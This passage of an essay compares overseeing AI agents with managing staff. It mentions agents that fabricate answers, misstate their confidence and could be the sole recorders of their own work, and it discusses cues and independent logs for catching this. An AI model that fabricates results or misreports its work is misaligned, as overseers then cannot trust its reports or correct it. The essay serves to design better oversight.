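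Managers also extrapolate from what they have seen an employee do. Someone who can explain a difficult tax rule can presumably add up a column of figures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes agents' abilities as "jagged", strong in some areas and weak in others. Agents may also fabricate answers, lose track of a long task, misstate how confident they are, or respond differently to a small change in wording. A manager who sees an agent do excellent work on a hard task therefore still has reason to check its work on easy ones.

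The few studies of how people respond to AI are not encouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research by Shaw and Nave on what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people barely questioned what an AI suggested and said they felt more confident even when it had made mistakes.

Still, it is easy to overrate how well managers read people. Spinellis also describes the case of Nick Leeson, a trader whose hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. His superiors had every human cue available and missed the problem. The inquiry blamed them for failing to understand the work, separate duties and act on warnings. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that recorded the trades. His case is a good reason not to let an agent write the only record of its own work, a precaution that doesn't depend on whether the person or agent looks honest.

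Overseers may be able to learn new cues that an agent's work might need a second look, such as a claim that names no file or command, a result rounder than the data allow, or a source nobody can find. But developers train new models to avoid known faults, so a cue that works this year may disappear from the next version while the underlying problem remains. Evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a command log or a test result, should stay useful for longer.

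### Organisations that people could not form

These differences suggest that the best way to organise agents may not resemble the way firms organise people. Much of what firms do is a response to facts about people. They have permanent departments because expertise takes years to build, and they avoid giving two teams the same job because one team's work would be wasted and its members would resent it.

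That kind of waste may be sensible with agents. An overseer facing a difficult choice between two designs could fork the agent, have each copy build one design, keep the better result and delete the other. The overseer could also create a team for only an hour, or restore a confused agent to an earlier state. An employer couldn't do most of these things with people, and employees treated this way would soon leave.

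Some human arrangements may still suit agents, but for different reasons. For example, separate teams protect expertise and careers in a company, whereas among agents they might stop one group's early mistake from reaching the others. Lattimer and colleagues found that whether ten agents do better as one group or several depends on the task, so an overseer can't simply copy or discard a company's organisation chart.

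Forking also runs into two of the limits described above. If five copies misunderstand the customer's request in the same way, the overseer gets five versions of the wrong product. Someone also has to choose between the versions, and at 15 minutes of review each, comparing five takes an hour and a quarter. Forking is therefore most attractive where a reliable test can be used to pick the best version.
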